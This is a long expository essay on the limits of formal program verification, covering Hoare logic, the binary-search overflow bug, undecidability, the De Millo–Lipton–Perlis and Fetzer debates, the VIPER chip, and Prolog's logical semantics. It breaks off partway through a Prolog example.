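# Why formal verification of real software has fallen short of full correctness: cases from Prolog to AI systems

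## What a proof of correctness claims

Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a computer program does what it should. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the ones the programmer expected. A proof is based on the program's text and covers every input. This is useful because there are usually far too many inputs to try. For example, a routine that multiplies two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible input pairs, as Meyer points out in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*.

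Over the past half-century, researchers have written proofs of correctness for compilers, operating-system kernels, network protocols and small neural networks. Many of them used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof people write in it. These proofs cover less than the phrase "proved correct" suggests, because they establish only that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. "The list is sorted" is not precise enough, since it leaves open what the list contains and which order counts. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, gives the precise version that whenever position i in a list of integers comes before position j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j.

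### Hoare triples and loop invariants

Attaching checkable statements to a program is an old idea. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace it to a talk of 1949 in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers write down assertions about a routine, so that someone else could check them one at a time. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made a formal method of this for flowcharts. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, carried the method over to programs written as text, with a notation that people now write as

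{P} S {Q}

and call a Hoare triple. S is a program. P, the precondition, describes the values of the variables before S starts, and Q, the postcondition, describes them after S finishes. The triple means: if P is true when S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true at the end.

Hoare's own example was a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction, with every variable a nonnegative integer:

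{true} r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q) {x = r + y·q and r < y}

The formula means that for any x and y, if the program finishes, then x equals the remainder r plus y times the quotient q, and r is smaller than y. It covers any x and y because the precondition "true" holds for every input.

This is hard to prove because the loop may run any number of times. Hoare's solution was a statement, now called a loop invariant, that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. Here it is x = r + y·q. Before the first pass, r is x and q is 0, so the invariant reads x = x + y·0, which is true. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, and since (r − y) + y·(1 + q) equals r + y·q, the invariant still holds afterwards. When the loop stops, its test y ≤ r has failed, so r < y. The postcondition follows from this and the invariant. Hoare's general rule has the same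 form, which is mathematical induction applied to a program. If {P and B} S {P} holds, then so does {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

### Partial correctness, total correctness and single properties

If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 from r forever and never produces an answer. The triple above is still true, because it applies only to runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving termination, and that the postcondition was necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

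Partial correctness means that every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition and terminates ends in a state satisfying the postcondition. A program that loops forever on every input is therefore partially correct with respect to any specification. Total correctness also requires every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition to terminate. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) extended Hoare's method so that one proof could establish both. The usual way to prove that a loop terminates is to find a non-negative integer quantity that decreases on every pass. For the division program that quantity is r, and the proof works once the precondition requires y > 0.

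A proof can also fall short because its specification is incomplete. Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, uses "property" for a specification that describes only some aspects of behaviour, such as one that forbids the program to crash on an illegal memory access. Proving that property is useful, but the program could still get every answer wrong. A sorting program, for example, could always return an empty list and still satisfy Wayne's definition of "sorted", so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the elements of the input. Foley and Hoare had to prove both properties when they verified the sorting program Quicksort in 1971. Paulson, in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, adds an optional third property, that elements with equal keys keep their original order, and then the limits on time and memory that apply in any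 real use.

### Binary search, proved and broken

Binary search finds a key in a sorted array by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the key. Let the array a have n elements, at positions 0 to n − 1:

```
low := 0;  high := n - 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:        low := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:   high := mid - 1
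    else:                   return mid
return "not found"
```

Binary search is easy to get wrong. Meyer presents five plausible versions that each fail, either on an array of one or two elements or because of overflow, before giving one that AutoProof, an automatic verifier from ETH Zurich, can prove correct.

The program above has this invariant: 0 ≤ low ≤ high + 1 ≤ n, every element to the left of low is smaller than the key, and every element to the right of high is larger. The invariant holds at the start because nothing lies to the left of low or to the right of high. During a pass low ≤ high, so mid, their average rounded down, lies between them and is a valid position. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, because the array is sorted, and low can safely move to mid + 1. If a[mid] is larger, high can move to mid − 1 for the same reason. If the loop ends without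 finding the key, low is greater than high, so no position remains where the key could be, and "not found" is the right answer. The program must stop because high − low + 1 is never negative and shrinks with each pass that does not return.

This is a complete proof of total correctness for mathematical integers. A Java `int`, however, has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2^31 − 1 (2,147,483,647). If low + high exceeds that limit, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and mid, which is half the sum, is also negative. The step "mid lies between low and high" is then false, and the program tries to read an element at a negative position.

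Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported this error in code he had written for Java's standard library, where it had been for about nine years. The same error was in the version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in his book *Programming Pearls*. It can appear only when an array has at least 2^30 elements (about a billion), a size that was not feasible when Bentley wrote.

A user had already reported the fault in May 2004, and the record at OpenJDK (2004) contains a small program that triggers it. The program fills an array of 1.1 billion bytes with zeros, puts a 1 in the last place and searches for it. The search should have returned 1,099,999,999, but Java stopped with an error about position −1,064,671,149. If one follows the search by hand, `low` is 1,065,625,000 after five passes and `high` is still 1,099,999,999. Their sum, 2,165,624,999, is too big for an `int` and wraps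 to −2,129,342,297. Halving that and rounding down gives the position in the error message.

The fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which is mathematically equal to (low + high) / 2 but never overflows.

Bentley's proof was correct for the integers it was about. Even in Java, the partial-correctness triple holds, because an overflowing sum always gives a negative position there. The search then crashes instead of returning a wrong answer, and a crash does not count as finishing successfully. In C, as Bloch notes, the result is unpredictable. Bentley himself had called his proof "still unfinished by some standards" and, as Meyer reports, named overflow among the errors it did not exclude. The bug lasted two decades even though Hoare had also published a warning in 1969. He described three things a machine might do with a number that is too large, and wrote that a proof relying on one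 of them holds only on a machine that behaves that way.

### From intention to machine

Overflow was one gap between the proof and the running program, and there are others. Full correctness means that a running system does everything its makers intend, and nothing else, in every case. This requires that the specification capture what the makers intend, that the source code meet the specification, that the compiled code behave as the source code says it should, and that the physical machine run the compiled code correctly in its environment. The proof checker must also be sound, because a faulty one could accept a false proof about any of these steps.

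No theorem can prove that a specification matches what somebody wants, because a theorem relates formal objects to each other and an intention is not a formal object. Lampson asks of the specification, "what standard would you judge it against?" It helps to prove that the specification has some desired consequence, or to run it and see whether people like the result. But some intentions are very hard to state formally. Wayne's example is a program that must tell parks from birds, a task that is easy to explain to a person with a few pictures. Specifications also leave things out, often including running time, and that omission can let an attacker work out a secret from how long a computation takes.

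Hoare's method applies to the step from specification to source code. A theorem can cover this step fully if the proof uses an accurate mathematical model of the programming language. This condition matters in practice. Bloch's article at first offered a repair for C that added two signed integers and relied on the overflow, but the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. Bloch corrected the repair in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

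A proof can also cover compiled code. One way is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the code it generates matches the source, although *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where loopholes could remain. Another way is to check the compiler's output for a particular program, as the developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 do on some processors.

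A proof about hardware can cover only part of how the hardware behaves. An engineer can prove that a chip design implements its instruction set, but the proof is about a model in which every signal is a clean zero or one. That model leaves out overheating and cosmic rays that flip bits in memory. Paulson observes that one could keep refining such a model, down to particle physics, and it would still be a model.

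Finally, the proof checker is also software. Its designers usually keep the part that accepts or rejects proofs (the proof kernel) small enough for people to inspect. They can also verify the kernel, but only with a checker that must itself be trusted.

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes in this way. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system built to make that base as small as possible, leaving only a small checking program in C and the specification of what counts as safe. The specification is part of the base because even a perfect proof of the wrong statement gives no protection.

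Even so, the proof is useful. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* reasonably argues that a reader who would otherwise have to trust many thousands of lines of code can instead examine a short list of explicit assumptions. Paulson likewise treats verification as a matter of degree, since each property proved adds to what people know about the program and lets testing concentrate on the assumptions. The claim becomes misleading when someone calls the program "correct" without stating those assumptions.

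### What no algorithm can decide

Two theorems show that no tool, however clever, can take over the provable links by deciding, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets it.

The first is the halting theorem, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936: no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program M and input x, whether M eventually stops when run on x. The blogger pron gives the short proof in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*. Suppose such an algorithm H existed. We could then write a program G that takes a program y as input and uses H to check whether y stops when run on its own text. G stops if H outputs no and loops forever if H outputs yes. When run on its own text, G therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it does not, so H is wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption.

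Rice's theorem extends this to nearly everything a specification might require. A program computes a partial function, which has no value for inputs on which the program never stops. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others compute a function that lacks it. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can decide for all programs whether the function a program computes has that property. For instance, no algorithm can decide for all programs whether a program always outputs the square of its input. The theorem is about what a program computes, not how it is written, so properties such as the number of lines can still be easy to check.

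Strictly, these theorems are about machines with unlimited memory, and real computers have finite memory. This difference is of little practical help, because a version of the same argument shows that any general method for finding out whether a program stops within n steps takes, in the worst case, about as long as running the program for n steps.

The theorems rule out a single algorithm that works for all programs, but they don't imply that any particular ordinary program lacks a proof. The division program and binary search both have proofs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent either one, because a person chose an invariant that suited each program. Checking a finished formal proof is also mechanical, even though no algorithm can always find one. Automatic tools work within this limit by accepting only restricted kinds of program, by sometimes answering "don't know", or by asking the user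 for the invariants.

Some programs behave in ways that nobody can prove, but people have to construct them on purpose. One such program searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from the axioms. According to pron, a version of this program is comparable in size to 100 to 200 lines of Python.

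Stephen Cook proved that, for simple programs with loops, Hoare's rules suffice to prove every true claim of partial correctness if, as Apt and Olderog state the conditions, the prover may use all true statements about the data and the logical language can express the intermediate assertions. These conditions are strong, since no proof system yields all the truths of arithmetic. But the main difficulty, both in Cook's argument and in practice, is finding the loop invariants. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) write in *Loop invariants* that full verification generally needs one for each loop, and that finding sound and useful ones remains a challenge.

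## Early program proofs and the objections to them, 1969 to 1991

When Hoare published his rules in 1969, proving a program correct meant writing an argument by hand and relying on other people to read it. The programs were short, and their authors usually published them to teach a method. Some of the programs were still wrong, and the best-known example is a text formatter by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur.

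### Naur's text formatter

Naur (1969), in *Programming by action clusters*, proposed that programmers turn the requirements into short sequences of statements and build the program from them. The example was a procedure of about 25 lines, with an informal proof. The problem, reprinted in Meyer (2018), *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*, is to take a text whose words are separated by blanks or newline characters and arrange the words in lines. The program may break a line only where the input has a blank or a newline, and it must fill each line as far as possible without exceeding MAXPOS characters. If MAXPOS is 10, the text "to be or not to be" should become two lines, "to be or" and "not to be".

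Naur's procedure reads one character at a time and collects the current word in a buffer. A blank or a newline marks the end of the word. If the current line has room for a blank and the word, the procedure writes both there. Otherwise it starts a new line with the word. If a word grows longer than MAXPOS characters, the procedure raises an alarm and stops.

Leavenworth, who reviewed the paper for *Computing Reviews* in 1970, noticed that the output normally begins with a blank, because the procedure puts a blank before the first word as well as between words. Ralph London found three more errors in 1971. One was that the procedure stops only when it reads a word that is too long, so on an ordinary text it keeps trying to read characters after the text has ended. London wrote a corrected version and proved it formally. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*,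 reported three errors that London had missed. One was that the procedure writes a word only after reading the blank or newline that follows it, so the last word never appears if nothing follows it.

Given the example above, Naur's procedure would write "to be or" with a stray blank in front, then "not to", and then wait for another character, leaving the final "be" in its buffer.

Goodenough and Gerhart were defending testing, which many researchers at the time dismissed because tests can reveal errors but can never show that none remain. According to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), Adrian Colyer's blog summary of a later paper by Meyer, Goodenough and Gerhart answered that many programs with published proofs contained significant errors, and counted seven in Naur's program. Testing would have caught at least one of them immediately, because the stray blank appears on almost any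 input.

Part of the trouble was the problem statement, which leaves open how the text ends and what to do with a word longer than MAXPOS, for which no output can satisfy all the rules. Goodenough and Gerhart therefore wrote a new specification, four times as long as Naur's. A decade later Meyer (1985), in *On Formalism in Specifications*, used their text to show how poorly even careful English works for specifications. It described the input as a stream of characters in one place and as a sequence of words in another. It required the output to match the input up to the point of an error, but a reader could take that point to be the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word. It relied on the idea of a line long before explaining it, and it included details of an end-of-text character that only some computers used. These criticisms are not equally strong. A reader of Colyer's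 summary objected to the first, because the specification only allows the input to be *viewed* as words, which is consistent with describing it as a stream of characters.

As a remedy, Meyer wrote the specification in mathematics and then translated it back into English. The English version is half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's. It allows the output to differ from the input only by having a single blank or newline wherever the input has one or more. Any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters must include a newline, and the number of newlines must be as small as possible. The specification also identifies the only case in which no such output exists, when the input contains MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters without a break, and prescribes what the program must do then.

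Meyer's specification is precise, but it differs slightly from Naur's problem. Take the text "a b c" with MAXPOS equal to 3. Naur's rule about filling each line allows only "a b" followed by "c". Meyer's specification also accepts "a" followed by "b c", because that layout also has one newline. A proof against Meyer's specification could therefore certify a program that breaks Naur's rule.

Naur's program was one of many. Gerhart and Yelowitz (1976), in *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies*, collected errors, inconsistencies and confusing points from published algorithms, many of which their authors had used to teach formal specification, systematic construction or correctness proofs. They looked for what the errors had in common and drew up guidelines for avoiding them. Because they were collecting errors, their survey can't be used to estimate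 what share of published proofs was faulty, but it did show that people who specialised in preventing errors made them in short programs they had chosen themselves. In *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, a report for NASA, Gerhart (1976) describes planning to assess the various methods of preventing and detecting errors, then giving this up as premature, partly because of errors in the papers that had shaped those methods.

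### How mathematicians come to believe a proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis went much further than Goodenough and Gerhart and argued that program verification was bound to fail. They began by observing that mathematicians make mistakes too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists had reached contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's error.

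Since proofs are this fallible, De Millo and colleagues attributed the reliability of mathematics to what happens after somebody has a proof. The mathematician tells colleagues about it and, if they are interested, writes it up and circulates a draft. Referees read it, then a wider audience does. Readers restate the result in their own terms and find new proofs of it (Gauss alone found at least half a dozen for the law of quadratic reciprocity). Others generalise the theorem, use it in further proofs or connect it with another field. Each step can expose an error, and mathematicians have reason to believe a theorem that survives them all, even though hardly anyone ever writes out the complete formal deduction.

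The journal printed several pages of letters in reply, under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Most were enthusiastic, but Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or does not, and that its correctness is not something "to be decided by a general election". This is true, but it only partly answers De Millo and colleagues, whose argument was about how people become confident that a theorem is true. They had themselves written that mathematicians think of an established theorem as formally provable.

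Lamport's practical point is harder to dismiss. The same issue of the journal contained a two-page policy for publishing programs, which had rules about Fortran dialects, indentation and comments but did not require authors to give any reason to think a program correct. Lamport compared an unverified program to a conjecture and proposed that authors should have to convince readers that a program is correct, as mathematicians do for their theorems. He was asking only for the human standard of proof that De Millo and colleagues had praised. They replied in print that Lamport had confused algorithms with programs. They agreed that people read proofs about algorithms, but said that the software businesses run is different.

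### Proofs that nobody wants to read

De Millo and colleagues then argued that program proofs cannot be checked in this way. They described verifications as long chains of substitutions, complicated but shallow, that run to dozens of pages for even a tiny program. Nobody would interrupt a colleague to explain one or sketch it on a napkin. In their view, since nobody reads these proofs, nobody corrects them, reuses them or finds a better version, and a programmer can only take them on faith.

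An earlier conference version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, has an example that the journal version lacks. Jim Morris implemented a fast text-search algorithm, which he had devised with Donald Knuth and Vaughan Pratt, in a text editor at Berkeley and proved it correct. Later, a system programmer who did not understand the algorithm replaced it with a much slower one. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that programmers will choose code they think they understand over code that somebody else has proved.

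W. D. Maurer of George Washington University replied point by point, and countered the claim about colleagues with a story about a fellow expert who could not work out why a certain program always terminates. The program sorts 100 numbers by moving an index I up and down the list, comparing the number at position I with the next one. If the two are in order, it raises I by one. If they are not, it swaps them and lowers I by one, unless I is 1, in which case it raises I by one. It stops when I reaches 100.

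The obvious quantity to use in proving termination, 100 − I, fails because it grows whenever the index moves back. Maurer was about a mile down the highway when the idea came of counting all the pairs in the list, neighbours or not, that are in the wrong order. If U is that number, then the quantity

2U − I + 99

works. It is never negative, because I is at most 99 whenever the program makes a comparison. If there is no swap, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1. A swap of neighbours reduces U by exactly 1, which lowers the quantity by 2, and moving back adds 1, so it still falls by 1. At position 1 a swap and a move up lower it by 3. Maurer drove back to tell the colleague.

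De Millo and colleagues replied that this helped their case, because the program had eleven lines and was "compact and clean and interesting". They doubted that Maurer would spend a drive home thinking about a report generator buried in somebody's accounting software. They seem right about what people enjoy reading. But the 1979 paper also argued that verification depends on people reading proofs, and that argument has aged worst.

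### Letting a machine do the checking

Maurer compared verifiers with compilers. Programmers once translated their programs into machine code by hand, and some objected when compilers took over the job. Programmers now trust the compiler, so they don't read the machine code. Maurer hoped that people would trust verifiers in the same way.

De Millo and colleagues had two reasons for thinking that machines would not help. The first was that formal proofs would be too long. They cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, starting from set theory and elementary analysis, would take about two thousand pages. Maurer answered that a formal proof can start from known theorems instead, just as an ordinary proof does. Formalising a proof in this way makes it perhaps ten or a hundred times longer, which is no obstacle to a computer. Maurer estimated that a machine executing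 a million instructions per second would need less than two hours to check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's derivation of elementary mathematics from logic.

Their other reason was that finding proofs automatically is hopeless in general. They cited a result that a computer would have to fill the observable universe to decide the truth of every formula up to a thousand bits long in a certain simple theory. Maurer objected that, as with the halting theorem, a limit on deciding every formula does not rule out proving a particular one. But Maurer agreed that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question for all but the simplest programs, and expected people to supply much of the proof, as users of proof assistants do.

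Thirty years later, in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) could cite Georges Gonthier's machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, the theorem Kempe had tried and failed to prove. They also described a case where the social process had failed. Thomas Hales had submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Much of it was computer calculation. After three years the reviewers believed it was correct but could not check it thoroughly, and Hales started a project to check it with proof assistants.

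Asperti and colleagues concluded that a proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why, two purposes that mathematicians had never needed to separate. A machine can certify the statement and leave the explanation to people. On this view, De Millo and colleagues gave a good account of explanation but were wrong to think that a proof nobody reads certifies nothing. Separating the two purposes would also let people rely on a machine-written proof that is too long to read.

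Asperti and colleagues also disputed the claim that long formal proofs are unmanageable. They argued that a program is itself a long text in a strict formal language, and most programs work most of the time. So people must already have ways of managing such texts, and they could apply them to proofs.

Even when a machine checks a proof, people must still decide whether the theorem is the right one to prove. That was much of the difficulty with Naur's formatter.

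### Specifications that are large and keep changing

De Millo and colleagues' strongest argument was about specifications. An algorithm's specification is short and can stay the same for centuries, but the specification of a compiler or an operating system fills volumes, and nobody believes it is complete. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for working uphill and another for working downhill. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. They also wrote that real specifications change daily or hourly, and that a proof of one program need not carry over to another that differs by a single line. If so, nobody could prove a large system correct by combining proofs of small algorithms.

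Maurer called the point about single lines one of the most important fallacies in the paper. When programmers change a correct program with care, most of the old proof remains valid, though a careless change to one line can ruin the program. Suppose a program consists of a main part and n subroutines, each with its own precondition and postcondition. The proof then has n + 1 parts, and whoever proves the main part can use the subroutines' conditions without examining their code. Rewriting a subroutine requires redoing only its part of the proof, provided its conditions stay the same. Maurer admitted that some ways of passing data between subroutines make the parts less independent.

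The reply works for changes to the code but is weaker when the specification changes, since new conditions can affect every part of the program that relied on the old ones. Figures from another letter suggest how common specification changes were. Richard Hill, a practitioner who agreed with De Millo and colleagues, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations. On average, their staff spent 48 percent of their hours on maintenance and enhancement. Enhancements requested by users took 40 percent of that time, and emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17 percent. Hill concluded that programmers needed ways to avoid wrong specifications much more urgently than ways to prove that programs meet them.

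Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, argued that the formal specification a verifier needs is itself a program, about as long as the one being verified and just as likely to contain mistakes. Verification would then show only that two programs agree. De Millo and colleagues liked this argument and added that if the specification were the more reliable of the two, there would be little reason to write the program.

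The strength of this objection depends on the software. The specification of sorting is much shorter than Quicksort and doesn't describe how to sort, so people still need the program. A payroll with 3,000 rates has no such short specification, because the specification has to list the rates, and whoever writes the list can copy one wrongly.

De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that requirements start out informal, so the step from the requirements to any formal text must be informal too. Maurer agreed, and said that verifiers had already given up the older view that correctness is entirely formal. Maurer expected the bugs that remained in verified programs to be errors in the specification, such as an omission that allows a program to post somebody a cheque for $0.00.

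### The message "VERIFIED"

Even a successful proof worried De Millo and colleagues. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into a verifier and comes back some hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer might then remove safeguards that now seem unnecessary, so that if the program did fail, it would fail badly. They called this the Titanic effect and cited Euclid, a programming language intended for verification. Its designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

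Maurer thought the scenario misdescribed a verifier's output, which would include the conditions the program requires and the results it guarantees as well as the verdict. The programmer would then know the limits within which the proof holds. A careful user would read the result with those limits in mind, but the Euclid designers, who were experts in verification, had still relied on the expectation of proof in place of a safeguard.

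De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real program. They observed that nobody had yet verified a working system, not even a Cobol program that prints cheques. Maurer said that verification had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive", and offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000, but conceded that the price made no commercial sense.

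The prediction was wrong. By 2009, Asperti and colleagues could cite correctness proofs for optimising compilers and parts of modern operating systems. But the objections about cost and specifications did not depend on the prediction, and they remain serious.

In their response, De Millo and colleagues also wrote that the only potential virtue of program proofs was the hope of perfection, and that anyone who claimed a smaller benefit should produce evidence that proving finds errors as well as ordinary testing does. This was a fair demand, and nobody had such evidence in 1979. Paulson's view that verification is a matter of degree contradicts the claim about perfection, since a proof that rules out one kind of failure is useful even if the program can fail in other ways. According to Asperti and colleagues, Lamport later complained that the 1979 paper had compared a reasonable engineering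 approach that ignored verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

### Fetzer and the physical machine

James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, reopened the dispute in 1988 in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He thought De Millo and colleagues had reached roughly the right conclusion for the wrong reason. If the only problem were that people do not read program proofs, they might start reading them. Fetzer argued that the obstacle was one of principle and would remain even if many people read the proofs.

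A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. Premises about an abstract machine are true by definition. Its ADD instruction adds two numbers because the machine is defined that way. For a physical computer, the same premise is a claim about how the hardware will behave, which observation can support or refute but never prove. People who call a program verified usually want to know what will happen when a real computer runs it. Fetzer concluded that the phrase "program verification" confuses these two cases, and that a complete guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

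Even a proof of binary search that allowed for overflow would assume that the processor's adding circuit works, which is the kind of assumption Fetzer had in mind.

Fetzer's article angered many researchers. Ten of them signed a joint letter in 1989 attacking the journal's editors for publishing it. Others replied that Fetzer was refuting a claim hardly anyone made. Hoare's 1969 paper supports both sides. Hoare looked forward to a time when people would establish the correctness of the program, the compiler and the hardware with mathematical certainty, which Fetzer called impossible for physical hardware. Yet in the same sentence Hoare added that confidence in the results would then be limited by the reliability of the electronics.

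A broader reply is that Fetzer's argument applies to all of engineering. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge is also reasoning about a model, and the real steel may have a crack in it. Maurer had made this comparison in 1979, writing that proofs in bridge engineering are approximations and still increase confidence. De Millo and colleagues had rejected it, arguing that engineers do not prove that bridges stand up. But engineers do calculate, and the calculations are useful even though they describe an idealised bridge. Fetzer's argument refutes the claim that a proof guarantees what a machine will do, but a proof about a model can still remove design errors.

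### The VIPER microprocessor

During this argument, a British project tried to extend proof to hardware. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a 32-bit microprocessor called VIPER for uses in which a failure could kill people. The designers kept it simple to make it easier to verify. For example, it has no interrupts, and it stops when a calculation overflows instead of continuing with a wrong number.

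The designers described the chip at four levels. A top-level specification defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. A "major-state" model divides each instruction into steps, such as fetching it from memory and carrying it out. A block model shows the chip's main components and how they connect. The last description gives the individual logic gates, and manufacturers worked from it. A complete proof of the design would have to link the top-level specification to the gates.

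Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, worked on the upper links with the proof assistant HOL. The evidence for each link was different:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification to major-state model | An informal proof by hand, then Cohn's complete machine-checked proof |
| Top-level specification to block model | Cohn's machine-checked proof, only partly complete |
| Block model to logic gates | Simulation of systematically chosen cases |
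| Logic gates to manufactured chip | Tests of the chips |

The publicity for VIPER was less careful and described the chip as proven to conform to its specification. Cohn objected to this kind of language in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). She explained that a logical proof relates one model of a device to another, and cannot be about the physical device or its designers' intentions. Fetzer had described the same limit, but Cohn had done the proofs herself and thought them worth doing.

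Besides that limit, VIPER lacked a completed proof that its gate-level design implemented its block model. Such a proof was possible in principle, since both are mathematical descriptions, but the verification relied on simulation instead. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who examined the work for NASA, also called the verification partial. A buyer who took "proof" to cover the whole design was therefore wrong on the facts, regardless of Fetzer's philosophical argument.

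The disagreement led to a lawsuit. Charter Technologies, a British company, had bought a licence to market VIPER technology, but sales were disappointing. In January 1991 the company sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented what its researchers had proved. The ministry contested the claim. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who later described the case in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), had predicted with two colleagues in 1987 that a court would one day have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. This case could have been the first to require such a decision, but Charter went into liquidation before it came to trial.

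## Prolog: how a logic language departed from logic

One objection to verification in 1979 was that a formal specification is itself a program, so a proof only shows that two programs agree. Logic programming, which researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh had been developing since the early 1970s, turns this into an advantage. The programmer writes the specification in logic and the computer runs it, so there is no second program that has to be proved to match it.

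In *Predicate Logic as Programming Language*, Kowalski (1974) recommended predicate logic because, unlike existing high-level languages, it had "no features which are meaningful only in machine terms". The same year, in *First order predicate logic as a high-level program language*, van Emden (1974) argued that logic would be a useful next step towards higher-level languages, and gave a version of Quicksort and a parser as examples. Kowalski later told the Royal Society that a complete specification and a program differ only in efficiency (quoted in Paulson and Smith, *Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions*).

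Prolog had a more practical origin. Alain Colmerauer wanted to automate conversation between people and machines, and had already built a system, used for many years, that translated Canadian weather reports from English into French. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) dates the first version of Prolog to 1972. Kowalski later wrote that logic programming would have had far less impact without Colmerauer's practical insights and David Warren's compiler.

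### Horn clauses, unification and resolution

Here is a complete logic program:

```
link(a, b).
path(X, X).
path(X, Z) :- link(X, Y), path(Y, Z).
```

Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". In the program, there is a link from a to b, everything has a path to itself, and there is a path from X to Z if there is a link from X to some Y and a path from Y to Z. Relations such as `link` and `path` are called predicates.

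Each line is a Horn clause, a rule with at most one conclusion and any number of conditions, none of them negated. The conclusion is the head of the clause. A fact is a clause with no conditions, and a query is a clause with conditions but no conclusion.

The query `?- path(a, b).` tests whether there is a path from a to b. Prolog looks for a clause whose head it can make identical to the query by giving values to variables, an operation called unification. The second line does not unify with the query, because X would have to be both a and b. The third line does, with X = a and Z = b. Resolution then replaces the query with the conditions of that clause, which become `link(a, Y), path(Y, b)`. The first of these goals unifies with the first line of the program if Y = b. That leaves `path(b, b)`, which unifies with the second line. No goals remain, so the query succeeds, and the steps form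 a proof that the path exists.

Variables in a query work the same way. The query `?- path(a, W).` has the answers W = a and W = b, and `?- path(V, b).` uses the same three lines in the other direction to find every starting point for b.

The exact meaning of such a program can be defined using its ground atoms, which are statements without variables, such as `path(b, a)`. With two constants and two predicates, there are eight. A model is a set of ground atoms that satisfies every rule: if it contains a rule's conditions for some values of the variables, it also contains the conclusion for those values. All eight atoms form a model, but an uninformative one, since everything is true in it. The atoms that belong to every model also form a model, called the least model. Here it consists of `link(a, b)`, `path(a, a)`, `path(b, b)` and `path(a, b)`.

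The least model can also be built from below. For a set I of ground atoms, let T(I) be the set of conclusions that follow from I by one application of a rule. The least model is then

T(∅) ∪ T(T(∅)) ∪ T(T(T(∅))) ∪ …

In the example, the first step gives the link and the two paths of length zero, the second adds `path(a, b)`, and later steps add nothing.

In *The Semantics of Predicate Logic as a Programming Language* (1976), van Emden and Kowalski proved that different definitions of a Horn-clause program's meaning agree. A ground atom is in the least model exactly when the rules logically imply it, and exactly when resolution can derive it. Resolution is therefore sound (it derives only what the rules imply) and complete (a derivation exists for everything they imply).

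This theorem is the basis for the claim that a logic program is its own specification. It applies to pure logic programs, whose answers depend only on what the rules mean, and it guarantees that a derivation exists, but not that a particular search will find it. Prolog in practice departs from these conditions in several ways.

### Depth-first search

Prolog always works on the leftmost goal and tries the clauses in the order the programmer wrote them. If a goal fails, Prolog backtracks, returning to the most recent choice and trying the next clause. The advantage of this depth-first search is that the computer stores only one line of attempts at a time. Hewitt, a critic of Prolog, writes in *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs* (2009) that his own earlier language, Planner, had adopted backtracking to save computing resources when computers were slow and had little memory.

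Suppose a programmer writes the rules for paths in this way instead:

```
path(X, Z) :- path(X, Y), link(Y, Z).
path(X, X).
```

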